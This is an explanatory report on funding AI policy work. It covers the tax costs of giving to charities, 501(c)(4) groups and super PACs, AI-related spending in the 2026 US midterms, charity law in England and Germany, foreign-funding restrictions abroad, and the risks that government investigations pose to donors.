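Super PACs can take any amount from individuals, companies and unions. Federal contractors may not give to them, which matters to AI developers that sell to the government. A super PAC must name its donors, but if the donor is a 501(c)(4) organization, the public may never learn whose money it was. Spending can be hard to trace too. Leading the Future, the largest AI super PAC network, sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarizes an investigation by The Intercept.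 A watchdog group alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules.

### What the deduction is worth

Take a donor with an income of $5 million who gives $1 million in cash to a public charity. Two rules that took effect in 2026 shrink her deduction. She can't deduct the first part of her gifts, up to 0.5 percent of her income (here $25,000), and although her top tax rate is 37 percent, each dollar she deducts saves her only 35 cents. Her federal income tax falls by

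$$0.35 \times (1{,}000{,}000 - 25{,}000) = 341{,}250,$$

so the gift costs her $658,750. Under the 2025 rules it would have cost her $630,000. The same gift to a 501(c)(4) organization costs the full $1 million.

Now suppose she gives shares worth $1 million for which she paid almost nothing, as founders and early employees often do. If she sold them, she would owe 20 percent in capital gains tax and another 3.8 percent on investment income, leaving her with $762,000, which is what she forgoes by giving the shares away. If she gives them to a public charity, the deduction lowers her cost to $420,750. If she gives them to a 501(c)(4) organization, she gets no deduction but owes no tax on the gain, so her cost is $762,000. Super PACs are the most expensive recipients of stock because tax law treats a gift of appreciated shares to a political organization as a sale, so she would owe $238,000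 in tax on shares she no longer had.

| Gift worth $1 million | Cost to donor: public charity | Cost to donor: 501(c)(4) organization | Cost to donor: super PAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | $658,750 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Shares that cost the donor almost nothing | $420,750 | $762,000 | $1,000,000 |

The table leaves out state taxes and assumes she has held the shares for more than a year. A 501(c)(4) organization normally pays no tax when it sells donated shares, but if it spends money on elections, it owes 21 percent of its investment income or of its election spending, whichever is smaller. If it sold these shares and spent $400,000 on election advertisements, it would owe about $84,000.

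For the same after-tax cost to the donor, a charity thus receives about 1.5 times as much as a 501(c)(4) organization if the gift is cash, and about 1.8 times as much if it is stock. The gap is sizable but hardly prohibitive. A donor who thinks a lobbying campaign will do twice as much good per dollar as another research report should still fund the campaign.

The tax incentive to give to charity nearly disappears for people who are rich in shares but not in income. A donor can deduct gifts of appreciated stock only up to 30 percent of her income each year, and can carry the excess forward for five years. An engineer who earns $500,000 a year and gives away $10 million in shares can therefore deduct at most $900,000 over six years, which saves her about $300,000 in tax. Giving the shares to a 501(c)(4) organization instead would cost her only about 4 percent more. If she also sells a large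 block of shares, the sale raises her income and lets her deduct more of the gift.

### Why charitable money cannot come back

Once a donor puts shares into a donor-advised fund, the charity that hosts the fund owns them. She can recommend grants but can't reclaim the shares, and any later rise in their value belongs to the host too. If the host makes a grant for a purpose that isn't charitable, it owes a 20 percent tax. A founder can't reclaim money from a private foundation either, even if she still chairs the board. No procedure lets a donor undo the gift by repaying the tax she saved.

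This matters a great deal for the staff of AI companies. In February 2026 investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion, and the company let current and former employees sell up to $6 billion of shares. All seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth, which Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* put at about $37.8 billion in total at that valuation. Donors who pledge can still choose the vehicle until they transfer the shares. But an employee who moved half of her shares into a donor-advised fund in 2023, when few people expected AI to become an election issue, can't use that half to support a candidate in 2028, even if she now believes the election matters more than anything a charity could do.

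She can partly get around the problem. If she was going to give $100,000 of her salary to charities this year, she can have the donor-advised fund make those gifts and spend the $100,000 on politics. But this frees only as much as she would otherwise have given to charity, which may be a tiny share of what the fund holds. An employee who hasn't yet decided between charity and politics is better off keeping some shares outside the fund. Employers' matching programs can give her a reason to donate them instead, since they usually match only gifts to charities.

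### The AI money in the 2026 midterms

AI money reached the 2026 elections mainly through two opposed networks. One of them, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 and supports light regulation and a single national standard that overrides state AI laws. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna gave another $25 million, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026). Brockman withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million, partly because of a revolt inside OpenAI, according to *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026).

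Leading the Future and its affiliates, including nonprofits, said they raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, NOTUS reported. Federal Election Commission filings showed $50.8 million for the super PAC and its affiliates, according to Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026). Some of the difference may have gone to the nonprofits, which don't have to file the same reports.

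The opposing network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. It includes Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) organization with ties to three super PACs, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. In announcing the second gift, Anthropic (2026) said that both were for public education and policy work and that the group could not use them to influence any candidate's election. This restriction limits how the group can spend Anthropic's money, but the gifts can still free other donors' money for elections. They do so only to the extent that the group would otherwise have spent that money on public education or policy work. For example, if it would have spent $10 million of other donors' money on public education, it can use Anthropic's money for that instead and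 spend the $10 million on elections.

Anthropic's employees also gave their own money. Transformer reported that by March 2026 they had donated $401,250 to campaigns supporting four candidates: Alex Bores in New York, Valerie Foushee in North Carolina, Scott Wiener in California and Manny Rutinel in Colorado. If all of this went directly to the candidates, fifteen people could have given it without breaking the federal limits. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide to the groups competing over AI policy, says that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and some of its researchers also gave to Public First's super PACs.

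Estimates of the total differ because they measure different things. Sataua uses a count that puts AI super PAC spending at $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. Gage uses another tracker, which had reached $72.3 million by November 6, with $27.9 million from the industry side and $44.4 million from groups that favor regulation. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts contributions instead, and reports that AI companies, executives and investors had given over $180 million to super PACs and to groups that don't disclose their donors. Contributions can exceed these spending totals for ordinary reasons. Leading the Future finished with just over $20 million in the bank, Anthropic's $40 million was not for elections, and some money went to state contests such as the Florida governor's race.

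Advocates of regulation thus outspent the industry side on congressional races by about 1.6 to 1, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that people worried about AI are too timid for politics. But the known donors to these groups are companies, investors, unions and individual AI workers, so the figure is weak evidence about how bold foundations are.

Bores's race drew more of the money than any other. He had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's AI safety law, and was running in the Democratic primary for the state's 12th congressional district. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. He came second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). So the industry network defeated the candidate it had singled out, but the winner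 also supported regulation.

In November Leading the Future lost its largest bet, a South Carolina Senate race on which it and an allied group spent $4.8 million. It also lost House races in Montana and North Carolina. Its candidate Jared Moskowitz kept his House seat in Florida, in a closer contest than most of the others it won. The Democrats Public First backed won, and the Republicans it backed mostly lost, though Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska won. Two newer groups did best. All six candidates Tomorrow Together opposed in the general election lost, as did all five Guardrails Alliance opposed.

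These win records are weak evidence of what the money achieved. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows that a super PAC can raise its success rate by backing favorites. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main network, reported a success rate of about 92 percent, but it had won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favorite and only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. The same caution applies to an earlier CNBC count, in which 25 of the 28 candidates backed by Leading the Future had won their primaries. Groups that opposed Republicans benefited from a wave in which Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats, and Gage herself warns that the effect of the money is hard to separate from that wave.

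In one poll, 56 percent of respondents called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, but more people named corruption or the cost of living (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation*). Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, concludes that AI mostly didn't decide people's votes, but that the new Congress makes strong AI legislation much more likely.

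### How much of it was about concentrated power

Donors gave very little of this money for the declared purpose of preventing extreme power concentration. When Anthropic explained its second gift, it asked for testing of dangerous models, independent evaluation, civil penalties and a government power to slow or block deployment. It mentioned authoritarianism once, in connection with export controls that would keep American technology from strengthening authoritarian AI abroad. None of these measures would restrain an American president who misused AI, and a power to block models would give the executive branch more power over AI companies. Some of the measures would still help prevent power concentration. For example, independent evaluators who look for dangerous capabilities might also find a model with secret loyalties.

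Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together come closer to opposing AI-enabled authoritarianism. According to Gage, they see the problem as who controls AI, not the technology itself, and their strategy is to make the industry's money toxic to politicians. Curi reported that Guardrails had raised $11.7 million by October 2026, with support from tech workers. Their work opposes the political power of companies and has less to do with military AI or state surveillance, which are central to the fear of a takeover by a head of government.

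Some donors were more concerned about concentrated power than the networks' programs suggest. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency fund, told Curi that he started giving because he feared that a rich and ruthless political group would frighten candidates into silence. Other donors also said that this worried them more than any particular policy. They were reacting to the ordinary power of money in politics, but that may turn out to be one route to extreme concentrations of power if AI companies become much richer.

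In the early primaries, the advertisements rarely mentioned AI and focused on issues such as immigration and health care, according to Political Bytes (2026). The content of the advertisements is weak evidence of what the money was for, because a network that wants friendly legislators will advertise on whatever issues win votes.

### The Center for AI Policy's appeal

Funding for political campaigns does not guarantee funding for lobbying, which is slower work. The Center for AI Policy, a small advocacy group in Washington, promoted AI safety legislation in Congress. In 2025 the major AI safety funders, including Open Philanthropy and Longview Philanthropy, declined to support it, and it appealed to the public for donations.

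Its director argued in a series of posts that the problem lay with the funders. He estimated that US AI governance had about three researchers for every advocate, which he considered backwards. He said researchers had produced a dozen good proposals that nobody was turning into legislative text or promoting in Congress, so further proposals added little. He attributed the imbalance to the grantmaking teams, which by his count had about four people with a research background for each one with an advocacy background, and almost nobody who had made grants at a traditional foundation. He expected such teams to feel more comfortable with research.

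He wrote that a formal procedure might have corrected this bias, but the funders had none. He had spent five years helping to run competitions for federal homelessness grants, in which judges scored applications against published criteria and applicants could see why they had lost. AI safety funders never told him how many meetings with congressional offices or edits to bills they expected for about $2 million. They also couldn't easily learn from experience. Unlike a malaria funder, who can check whether malaria has declined, a governance funder may not find out whether a policy paper helped until it is too late to matter.

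Readers who doubted him argued that when every major funder has considered and rejected a group, an outsider should suspect that they know of a problem. Funders hear in private whether an advocate has offended congressional staff, pushed unrealistic bills or crowded out better groups, and they have strong reasons not to say so in public. The center itself reported that one funder had heard from third parties that funding it wasn't a good use of money. The doubters added that if politics had been the only obstacle, the funders could have steered less constrained donors toward the group or praised its work openly. They also pointed out that other advocacy organizations weren't in such trouble.

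The director replied that he would have accepted specific criticism but had received none. One donor had described judging groups by how much good their bills would do and how close the bills had come to passing. The director thought the center should do well by that standard, because its bills were less likely to pass than others but would achieve much more. Funders may also have been put off by the early departure of a co-founder they knew and trusted, which he thought they gave too much weight.

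Outsiders can't check his claim that funders misjudged his group, because they would see only silence whether the funders' reasons were good or bad. The doubters' strongest evidence is that other advocates did get money, such as the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants that year to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and the AI Policy Institute. Those grants are evidence against a general refusal to fund advocacy, but they don't refute his broader claim that funders spend too much on research, since funders can support several advocacy groups and still do that. His ratio doesn't prove the broader claim either, because the number of advocates a field needs depends on whether it is short of good proposals or of people to promote them. Few bills on power concentration exist yet, so the shortage there may well be of proposals.

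### Should worried donors give to candidates?

Some people conclude that Americans who fear for their democracy should give to candidates instead of organizations. They think the danger is already here because President Trump has put loyalists into formerly independent posts, prosecuted opponents and defied court orders. Congress can investigate a president, withhold money and refuse to confirm his nominees, so it matters who serves there while AI makes the executive branch more powerful. On this view, a candidate is worth supporting, whatever her position on AI, if she would check a president who overreached and can win a seat from someone who wouldn't.

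The contribution limits let donors of moderate wealth give as much directly to a candidate as a billionaire can. Dustin Moskovitz can outspend a software engineer a thousand times over on research, but neither can give a federal candidate more than $7,000. Giving the maximum to every candidate on one recommended list for the midterms came to $64,000, which a high earner who gives away a tenth of her income could afford. Direct gifts also buy more advertising than the same sum in a super PAC, because broadcasters must sell candidates airtime at their lowest rates in the weeks before an election. Early gifts are more useful still because they can influence who wins the primary and let a campaign plan its budget, while money that arrives in the last six weeks is often wasted.

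Nobody has a reliable figure for how many votes the money buys, and this is the weak point in the case for political giving. If, for illustration, another $1 million raised a candidate's chance of winning a close race by two percentage points, a $7,000 gift would raise it by 0.014 points, or one chance in about 7,000, and each additional seat would cost donors $50 million. If the effect were ten times smaller, a seat would cost $500 million and most charities would look like a better use of the money. Bores lost despite the $15 million spent supporting him, though this was outside money, which can make a candidate look like someone else's creation. The Democratic wave in November was so large that few seats can have depended on one more donation, but donors who gave in 2025 could not have known that.

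Partisanship is a harder problem for the AI part of the argument. Most candidates who have made AI safety a major theme are Democrats, so funding them may lead Republicans to see it as a Democratic issue. Leading the Future points out that regulation will need 60 votes in the Senate. Even if Democrats end up with 56 seats, which Hashim thought possible on the morning after the election, they will need at least four Republicans. Public First tried to avoid the problem by backing candidates from both parties, but most of its Republicans lost. A donor mainly worried about an overreaching president may accept the risk of alienating Republicans, since she is giving to change the majority, but one who wants a lasting law against AI surveillance has more reason to hesitate.

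A political gift can also hurt the donor's career. Gifts above $200 are public, and even people who argue for such giving advise anyone who would accept a political appointment in the Trump administration not to give to Democrats or to Republicans who oppose Trump. Career civil servants have legal protection, but anecdotes suggest that some have suffered for their donations. The advice rules out gifts from some of the people who understand AI policy best, but an expert inside an agency might do more to prevent an abuse than a $7,000 gift would. Most foreign citizens who work in American AI companies can't give at all.

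The argument is therefore most convincing for a citizen or green card holder who doesn't want a government job and can give early in a close race. She wouldn't get a deduction, so at a 32 percent tax rate each $7,000 gift would cost her as much as giving about $10,300 to charity.

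## Charity law and foreign-funding rules outside the United States

Charities in England and Germany may also argue for changes in the law, but their limits depend more on their purpose than on how much they spend. Outside democracies, the main legal obstacle is often the recipient's own government, which can ban foreign funding or punish people who accept it.

### England and Wales

An organization with a political purpose can't be a charity in English law. In the leading case, *McGovern v Attorney-General*, Amnesty International sought charitable status for a trust it had set up for some of its activities. The High Court refused in 1982 because the trust's main objects included changing the laws of Britain and other countries. The judge accepted that a trust could be charitable if it only researched human rights and published the results.

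The usual justification for the rule, first given in 1917, is that a court has no means of judging whether a change in the law would benefit the public, so it can't call a gift to secure that change charitable. *Case Comment* (1983), a Canadian note on the Amnesty judgment, complicates this argument by noting that courts require proof of public benefit for some purposes but assume it for others.

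The rule applies to an organization's purposes, so a charity can still be politically active in pursuit of a nonpolitical purpose. The Charity Commission's *Campaigning and political activity guidance for charities* (2022), written by the regulator for England and Wales, allows this as long as politics isn't the charity's "continuing and sole activity", and it sets no spending limits. In one of its examples, a charity that preserves a village puts all its resources into fighting a planned development. The regulator accepts this because the campaign serves the village and the trustees keep the decision under review. A large American charity that put all its resources into fighting a bill would soon exceed its lobbying limit.

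English charity law defines political activity more broadly than American tax law defines lobbying. Political activity includes attempts to change legislation or the policy or decisions of any public body, at home or abroad. Asking a ministry to rewrite its terms for buying AI is therefore political activity in England, although it wouldn't be lobbying in the United States. Demanding that a government obey existing law doesn't count as political activity, nor does campaigning to change a private company's behavior.

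The Charity Commission would presumably reject a group whose whole purpose was to get Parliament to ban live facial recognition by the police, as it would the group in its guidance that exists to oppose a new airport runway. A charity that promotes human rights, a purpose the law has accepted since the Human Rights Act of 1998, could campaign for the same ban alongside research and legal help. It could brief members of Parliament, organize a petition and tell the public how each member had voted. The campaign must fit the charity's purpose. The Commission's shorter guide, *Political activity and campaigning by charities*, gives the example of an animal sanctuary, which may not campaign for human rights overseas. A charity that exists to teach computer science might similarly struggle to justify a campaign about police cameras.

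Some English charities, like some American foundations, do less than the law allows. The regulator says that in its experience these charities have been too cautious and have censored their own campaigns, but it doesn't estimate how many have done so.

### Germany after the Attac decision

German tax law treats a purpose as charitable only if it is on a statutory list, which includes environmental protection, education and consumer protection. Attac, a network critical of globalization, based its claim to charitable status on the entries for popular education and support of the democratic state. From 2010 to 2012 it campaigned for many causes, including a wealth tax, a tax on financial transactions and a 30-hour working week. A tax office refused it charitable status for those years. A court in Hesse sided with Attac in 2016, and the federal finance ministry then joined the appeal and argued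 against Attac.

The Bundesfinanzhof's *Politische Betätigung und Gemeinnützigkeit* (2019), a judgment of Germany's highest tax court, overturned the Hesse decision. It held that influencing political opinion is not a charitable purpose, and that a charity may do so only to further a listed purpose. Political education qualifies only if it is intellectually open, not if an organization uses it to win people over to its own views. The case went back to Hesse, where Attac lost, and the Bundesfinanzhof's *Gemeinnützigkeit und politische Betätigung* (2020) confirmed the principle. Attac (2021) took the matter to the Federal Constitutional Court and complained that foundations could no longer fund its projects.

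Environmental groups kept a good deal of freedom. The tax court had ruled in 2017 that a charity could support a popular initiative to return energy grids to public ownership, because this served environmental protection. Groups concerned with democracy itself have much less freedom. They may work out proposals on current political questions but may not take concrete steps to get them adopted, according to *Verlust der Gemeinnützigkeit eines Vereins wegen politischer Betätigung oder Verletzung der Rechtsordnung* (2023), a paper by the German parliament's research service.

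The penalty is severe because tax offices have no graduated sanctions. They can overlook a trivial breach, but for any other breach the organization loses its charitable status and the right to issue receipts for deductible donations. The Bündnis für Gemeinnützigkeit's *Vorschläge zur Modernisierung des Gemeinnützigkeits- und Steuerrechts in der 21. Legislaturperiode* (2026), a set of reform proposals from nonprofit umbrella groups, says that losing this status typically threatens an organization's survival, less because of the tax bill than because partners, donors and funders turn away. A 2024 motion in the German parliament stated that several other organizations had lost their status since the Attac ruling.

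The research service also notes that the federal finance ministry may instruct a state's finance ministry on how to decide an individual organization's case. A charity that criticizes the federal government's surveillance thus depends on tax officials whom that government can direct, though the charity can challenge their decision in court.

Very little has changed in the statute since 2019. The coalition that took office in 2021 promised to remove the uncertainty, as the nonprofit alliance Allianz Rechtssicherheit für politische Willensbildung (2024) reminded it. An administrative decree now lets charities comment occasionally on politics outside their stated purposes. A 2024 draft law would have put this into the tax code as section 58, number 11, and the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, a civil liberties litigation group, welcomed it. The coalition collapsed that November, and the clause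 never became law. A different section 58, number 11, in force since January 2026, allows charities to run solar panels, as Doedt (2026) explains in *Steueränderungsgesetz 2025*. The same reform also made e-sports a charitable purpose, according to the bill printed by the Deutscher Bundestag.

Human rights still weren't on the list in June 2026, according to the Allianz Rechtssicherheit für politische Willensbildung's *Stellungnahme zum Referentenentwurf Jahressteuergesetz 2026 (JStG 2026)* (2026), and the finance ministry's May draft tax act didn't add them. The alliance represents 240 organizations that want the law changed, so it has an interest in stressing the danger, but its description of the tests matches that of parliament's neutral research service.

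A German campaign against police facial recognition would therefore have to find another purpose on the list that it could plausibly serve.

| Activity | England and Wales | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Publishes a balanced study of police facial recognition | Allowed if it serves the charity's purpose | Allowed as research or open political education |
| Presses the police to obey existing privacy law | Campaigning, which is not political activity | Needs a listed purpose; human rights is not one |
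| Presses legislators for a ban | Allowed as a means to a wider charitable purpose | Needs a listed purpose, and must stay secondary to the charity's other work |
| Urges a company to stop selling the software to police | Not political activity | Doubtful; consumer protection might cover some of it |
| Exists only to obtain a ban | Cannot be a charity | Cannot be a charity on that basis |

In either country the campaigners can form an organization without charitable status. It would be free to campaign, but charitable foundations would find it harder to fund.

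Law is only one reason European foundations have funded little of this work. The European AI & Society Fund's *Who's funding AI & Society work in Europe?* (2023), based partly on interviews with 11 foundations, found that most were slow to move into the subject. It attributed this to legal or institutional obstacles, risk aversion and a perceived lack of technical expertise, but did not report how much each mattered. Some staff and trustees considered the field too complicated. The fund's grantees relied heavily on three foundations (Open Society, Bosch and Luminate), and several worried about strategy reviews under way at some of their funders. A change of priorities at one of the three could have hurt a German campaign against surveillance as badly as the Attac ruling did.

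### Host governments' control of foreign money

An American private foundation that wants to fund a group abroad must either establish that the group is equivalent to an American public charity or exercise expenditure responsibility. Both take time and incur legal fees but seldom prevent a grant, whereas the recipient's government can block one.

India's Foreign Contribution (Regulation) Act requires nonprofits to register with the home ministry before they accept money from abroad. To qualify, a group must normally have existed for three years and have a record of spending, so a new organization that studied police use of AI would have to ask the ministry's permission for a particular grant. News publishers, political parties and candidates can't take foreign money at all. Since 2020, the law has also barred registered groups from passing foreign funds to other groups, so a new project can't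 receive them through a fiscal sponsor, as new American projects often do. The ministry can suspend or cancel a registration. Amnesty International's Indian arm stopped work in 2020 after the authorities froze its bank accounts.

Russia goes much further. Its "foreign agent" law, passed in 2012, makes groups and individuals on an official register label what they publish and report on their finances. Since 2022 officials have been able to add people they consider to be under foreign influence, even if those people receive no foreign money. A 2015 law lets prosecutors declare a foreign organization "undesirable", which makes it a crime to finance the organization and means Russians can be prosecuted for taking part in its work. The MacArthur Foundation, now a member of the Humanity AI coalition, closed its Moscow office within months. In 2025 a Russian court sentenced Grigory Melkonyants,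 who had led the country's best-known group of independent election monitors, to five years in prison over alleged ties to an "undesirable" European network.

His case shows that a grant can be legal in the donor's country and still be used as evidence against the person who receives it. Secrecy protects the recipient only until someone discovers the payment, and a hidden grant may then look worse than an open one would have.

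A Chinese law in force since 2017 puts foreign nonprofits under police supervision. It requires them to have an official Chinese sponsor or partner and bars them from political activity. A foreign donor would therefore have to involve the police to pay openly for research on police surveillance in China.

Governments can adopt such rules quickly while a democracy is weakening. In 2024, Georgia passed a law requiring groups that received more than a fifth of their income from abroad to register as serving a foreign power's interests. A year later, it began requiring government consent for foreign grants. A funder that waits until a government has begun to abuse AI may no longer be able to pay the local groups best placed to object.

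### Foreign money in Washington

In 2025, Georgia's government defended a further law as a copy of the American Foreign Agents Registration Act of 1938. Under the American act, a "foreign principal" can be a foreign foundation or private individual as well as a government. Anyone who tries to influence American policy or public opinion at a foreign principal's request or under its direction may have to register with the Justice Department, disclose the payments and label the material. A willful violation can lead to five years in prison.

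Foreign funding alone doesn't create this duty to register. If a British foundation gives a Washington think tank general support and the think tank chooses its own positions, the think tank usually isn't the foundation's agent. The risk of being treated as an agent is much greater if the foundation asks it to persuade the Pentagon to adopt a particular contract clause. The act covers attempts to influence agencies as well as Congress. A group that lobbies for a private foreign funder can often register under the ordinary lobbying disclosure law instead, as long as no foreign government or political party is the main beneficiary.

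In February 2025 the US attorney general limited criminal charges under the Foreign Agents Registration Act to conduct resembling traditional espionage. This lowered the risk of prosecution for think tanks, but the duty to register remains, and a later attorney general could reverse the change. A careful foreign funder will therefore prefer giving general support to giving detailed instructions, which leaves it with less control over how its money is spent.

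### Longview's excluded countries

The eligibility rules in Longview Philanthropy's 2026 call for proposals on power concentration reflect such barriers. They exclude applicants operating in 31 countries and territories, including Russia, Belarus, Iran, Venezuela, Myanmar and Hong Kong, along with five regions of Ukraine that Russia claims. Longview also can't make grants to individuals in India or China, and it may fund Indian nonprofits only if they have registered under the foreign contribution law.

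Longview doesn't give a reason for excluding each country, though many of them are or have been subject to sanctions. American sanctions cover nearly all dealings with Cuba, Iran and North Korea, but permit some nonprofit work. Most other programs apply only to named people, companies and agencies. Sanctions on particular politicians in Bosnia and Herzegovina don't forbid a grant to a university in Sarajevo, yet Longview excludes the whole country. It also excludes Syria, where the United States ended its general sanctions program in 2025.

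The list is therefore probably wider than the law requires, for understandable reasons. An American funder can owe a civil penalty for paying someone on a sanctions list even if it didn't know the person was listed. Banks sometimes refuse lawful transfers to countries they consider risky. A grantmaker that expects few applications from Chad or Guinea-Bissau may not find it worth paying lawyers to work out which grants would be legal.

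In the part of its call about oversight of government AI, Longview concentrates on democracies because it says that influencing authoritarian governments' use of the technology seems "much less tractable", meaning that a grant is less likely to achieve anything. It remains open to proposals on the subject. Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Egypt and Vietnam aren't on its list of exclusions, so Longview's published rules don't bar applicants there, though they would face this doubt about results and possibly obstacles under local law.

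In 2019 Moscow police used facial recognition to find and arrest Nikolay Glukhin, who had carried a cardboard figure of a jailed activist on the metro. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2023 that Russia had violated his privacy and freedom of expression. But Russia had already left the European human rights system, and the ruling gave Russians no practical way to stop the police from using facial recognition like this. The same legal work might have changed the rules in a country whose courts and legislature can restrain the police.

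A government that bans foreign grants also makes the remaining work less likely to succeed, so legal access and the chance of success are hard to separate. But a funder deterred only by a legal bar can look for a lawful route, such as funding a group in exile, while one who doubts that any work would succeed has no reason to look. If compliance staff rule out a country before anyone examines a proposal, the funder never learns which obstacle applies.

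As a result, funded work is poorly matched to where repression occurs. Police in Xinjiang have combined data from cameras, phones and checkpoints to select people for questioning and detention, and Moscow's police have used facial recognition against protesters. Outside funders have very little access to either place. Their published grants go mainly to work in democracies, where the worst abuses are still mostly predicted. Private grants might change this picture, but they are kept undisclosed for good reason. Some work on authoritarian states can still be done from a distance. Researchers abroad can study procurement records and leaked files, exiles can document how the systems affect people, and campaigners in democracies can press companies to stop selling the equipment.

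## Investigations, subpoenas and donors' fear of retaliation

A legal grant can still bring its donor trouble in the United States, because the government can cost a charity and its funders a good deal of money without winning a case against them. Since September 2025, the Trump administration has ordered several agencies to investigate who funds groups that it links to political violence. In disputes about AI, House Republicans have asked the IRS to examine opponents of data centers, and OpenAI has subpoenaed some of its critics.

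### What an investigation costs

In an audit, the IRS checks whether a charity's filings are accurate and whether it still qualifies for tax exemption, according to *IRS Investigations of Nonprofits*, a guide from ICNL, a legal organization that supports civil society. The charity has to find old records, prepare its staff for interviews and pay tax lawyers. It usually gets none of this money back, even if the auditors find nothing wrong.

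The IRS generally revokes a charity's tax exemption only after an audit, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Directs IRS to Police Tax-Exempts on Political Violence* (2025). A charity that wants to fight the decision in court must first exhaust its appeals within the agency. The process can take years, which protects charities from sudden punishment but also gives cautious donors time to give elsewhere.

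A subpoena is an order to hand over documents or testify, and the recipient need not be suspected of anything. A foundation might get one only because it funded an organization under investigation. It would then have to search its staff's emails, including frank ones about why they chose the grant, and pay lawyers to argue over what it must disclose. Banks are another worry because they have to report suspicious transactions to the government without telling the customer, and they can close accounts they find too much trouble.

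The Southern Poverty Law Center (SPLC), a civil rights group that tracks extremists, lost money this way in 2026. On April 21 the Justice Department indicted it, alleging that it had defrauded donors by secretly paying informants inside groups such as the Ku Klux Klan. The SPLC pleaded not guilty, and the IRS hadn't revoked its tax exemption. But the three big donor-advised fund sponsors affiliated with Fidelity, Vanguard and Charles Schwab stopped sending it grants. ProPublica found that the SPLC had received $20 million through them in three years, and that they supplied roughly 7 percent of its contributions in 2025.

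Vanguard Charitable pauses payments when an organization faces formal charges. The other two reserve the right to stop them when a government body merely opens an investigation. An official can therefore cut off some of a charity's income with very little government time or money. Samuel Brunson, a law professor who studies nonprofits, told ProPublica that a hostile legislator could do this kind of harm "without having to prove anything".

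The SPLC can survive the loss because it has an endowment of over $738 million, according to Nonprofit Law Blog's *DAFs and Southern Poverty Law Center*. A new group that studies government use of AI would have no such reserve. It may also depend more on donor-advised funds, where many employees of AI companies have put their shares. If a sponsor blocks a grantee, a donor can ask to move her balance to another sponsor, as one retired Fidelity executive told ProPublica she planned to do.

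### How a small risk can stop a modest grant

Suppose a foundation with $1 billion is considering a $300,000 grant to a group that tracks how federal agencies use AI for surveillance. The foundation believes the grant would do as much good as $400,000 spent on its next-best option, a gain of $100,000. But it thinks the grant would add a 2 percent chance of an investigation costing $1 million in legal fees and staff time, and a 0.2 percent chance of losing its tax exemption for five years.

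The second risk matters more. If the foundation's investments earn $70 million a year, it now pays 1.39 percent of that in tax. Without its exemption it would pay the 21 percent corporate rate, or about $13.7 million more each year and $68.6 million more over five years. The expected cost of the grant, on top of the $300,000, is

$$0.02 \times 1{,}000{,}000 + 0.002 \times 68{,}600{,}000 = 157{,}200.$$

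This is more than the extra $100,000 of good, so the foundation declines. It doesn't have to be risk-averse to decline, because the calculation gives no special weight to bad outcomes. Another foundation, with $10 million and an interest only in AI surveillance, might face the same odds.

| | Foundation with $1 billion | Foundation with $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost of an investigation | $20,000 | $20,000 |
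| Expected cost of losing the exemption | $137,200 | $1,372 |
| Total expected cost | $157,200 | $21,372 |
| Extra good from the grant | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Decision | Decline | Give |

The larger foundation has a hundred times as much to lose, but its grant does no more good than the same grant from a smaller donor. A foundation with many programs also risks harm to its other work, in addition to tax. If it works with federal agencies on vaccines or schools, a quarrel over surveillance could damage that work. Good Ventures, for example, has to consider its malaria programs as well as AI. A donor who funds only this cause has no other programs to protect, and if she avoids the subject, she abandons her reason for giving.

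The probabilities are invented, and real foundations have to guess them too. The large foundation's decision changes if it thinks the chance of losing its exemption is below about one in 860, but nobody can estimate such a small chance that precisely. A frightening news story could easily raise a trustee's guess tenfold. The example also understates the potential harm to the small foundation, since a $1 million legal bill would be a tenth of its endowment. The calculation covers only the risk added by one more grant, which may be close to zero for a foundation the government has already singled out.

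The tax bill also does not always grow with the endowment. The New York Post calculated what three groups of nonprofits would have owed for 2024 at the corporate rate (Franey, 2026, *Trump admin set to target George Soros nonprofit, Southern Poverty Law Center*). The Open Society Foundations, the network founded by the investor George Soros, would have owed $163.6 million, but the Southern Poverty Law Center (SPLC) only about $354,000. A charity like the SPLC, which raises money from the public, would suffer more from its donors losing their deductions than from the tax itself.

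### From the presidential memorandum to criminal investigations

On September 25, 2025, two weeks after the murder of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk, Trump signed the memorandum NSPM-7, *Countering Domestic Terrorism and Organized Political Violence* (2025). In it he attributed recent attacks, including two attempts on his life and a shooting at an immigration facility in Dallas, to organized, funded campaigns.

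He ordered the FBI-led Joint Terrorism Task Forces to investigate "institutional and individual funders" who sponsor or aid political violence, along with the officers and employees of such organizations. The Treasury Department was to trace the money and advise banks on reporting suspicious payments. The IRS was to make sure no tax-exempt organization financed political violence "directly or indirectly", and to refer offenders to the Justice Department. Federal agents were to question people they arrested about who had paid for their activities.

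The memorandum's stated targets are people who commit or finance crimes, and agencies must act within existing law. Critics object mainly to how it describes the people investigators should look for. Trump wrote that the violence came under the umbrella of "anti-fascism" and listed beliefs that he said commonly motivated it, such as anti-capitalism and "extremism on migration, race, and gender". The memorandum doesn't mention AI, but a group that warns of an authoritarian takeover by the head of government uses language close to what Trump told investigators to watch for.

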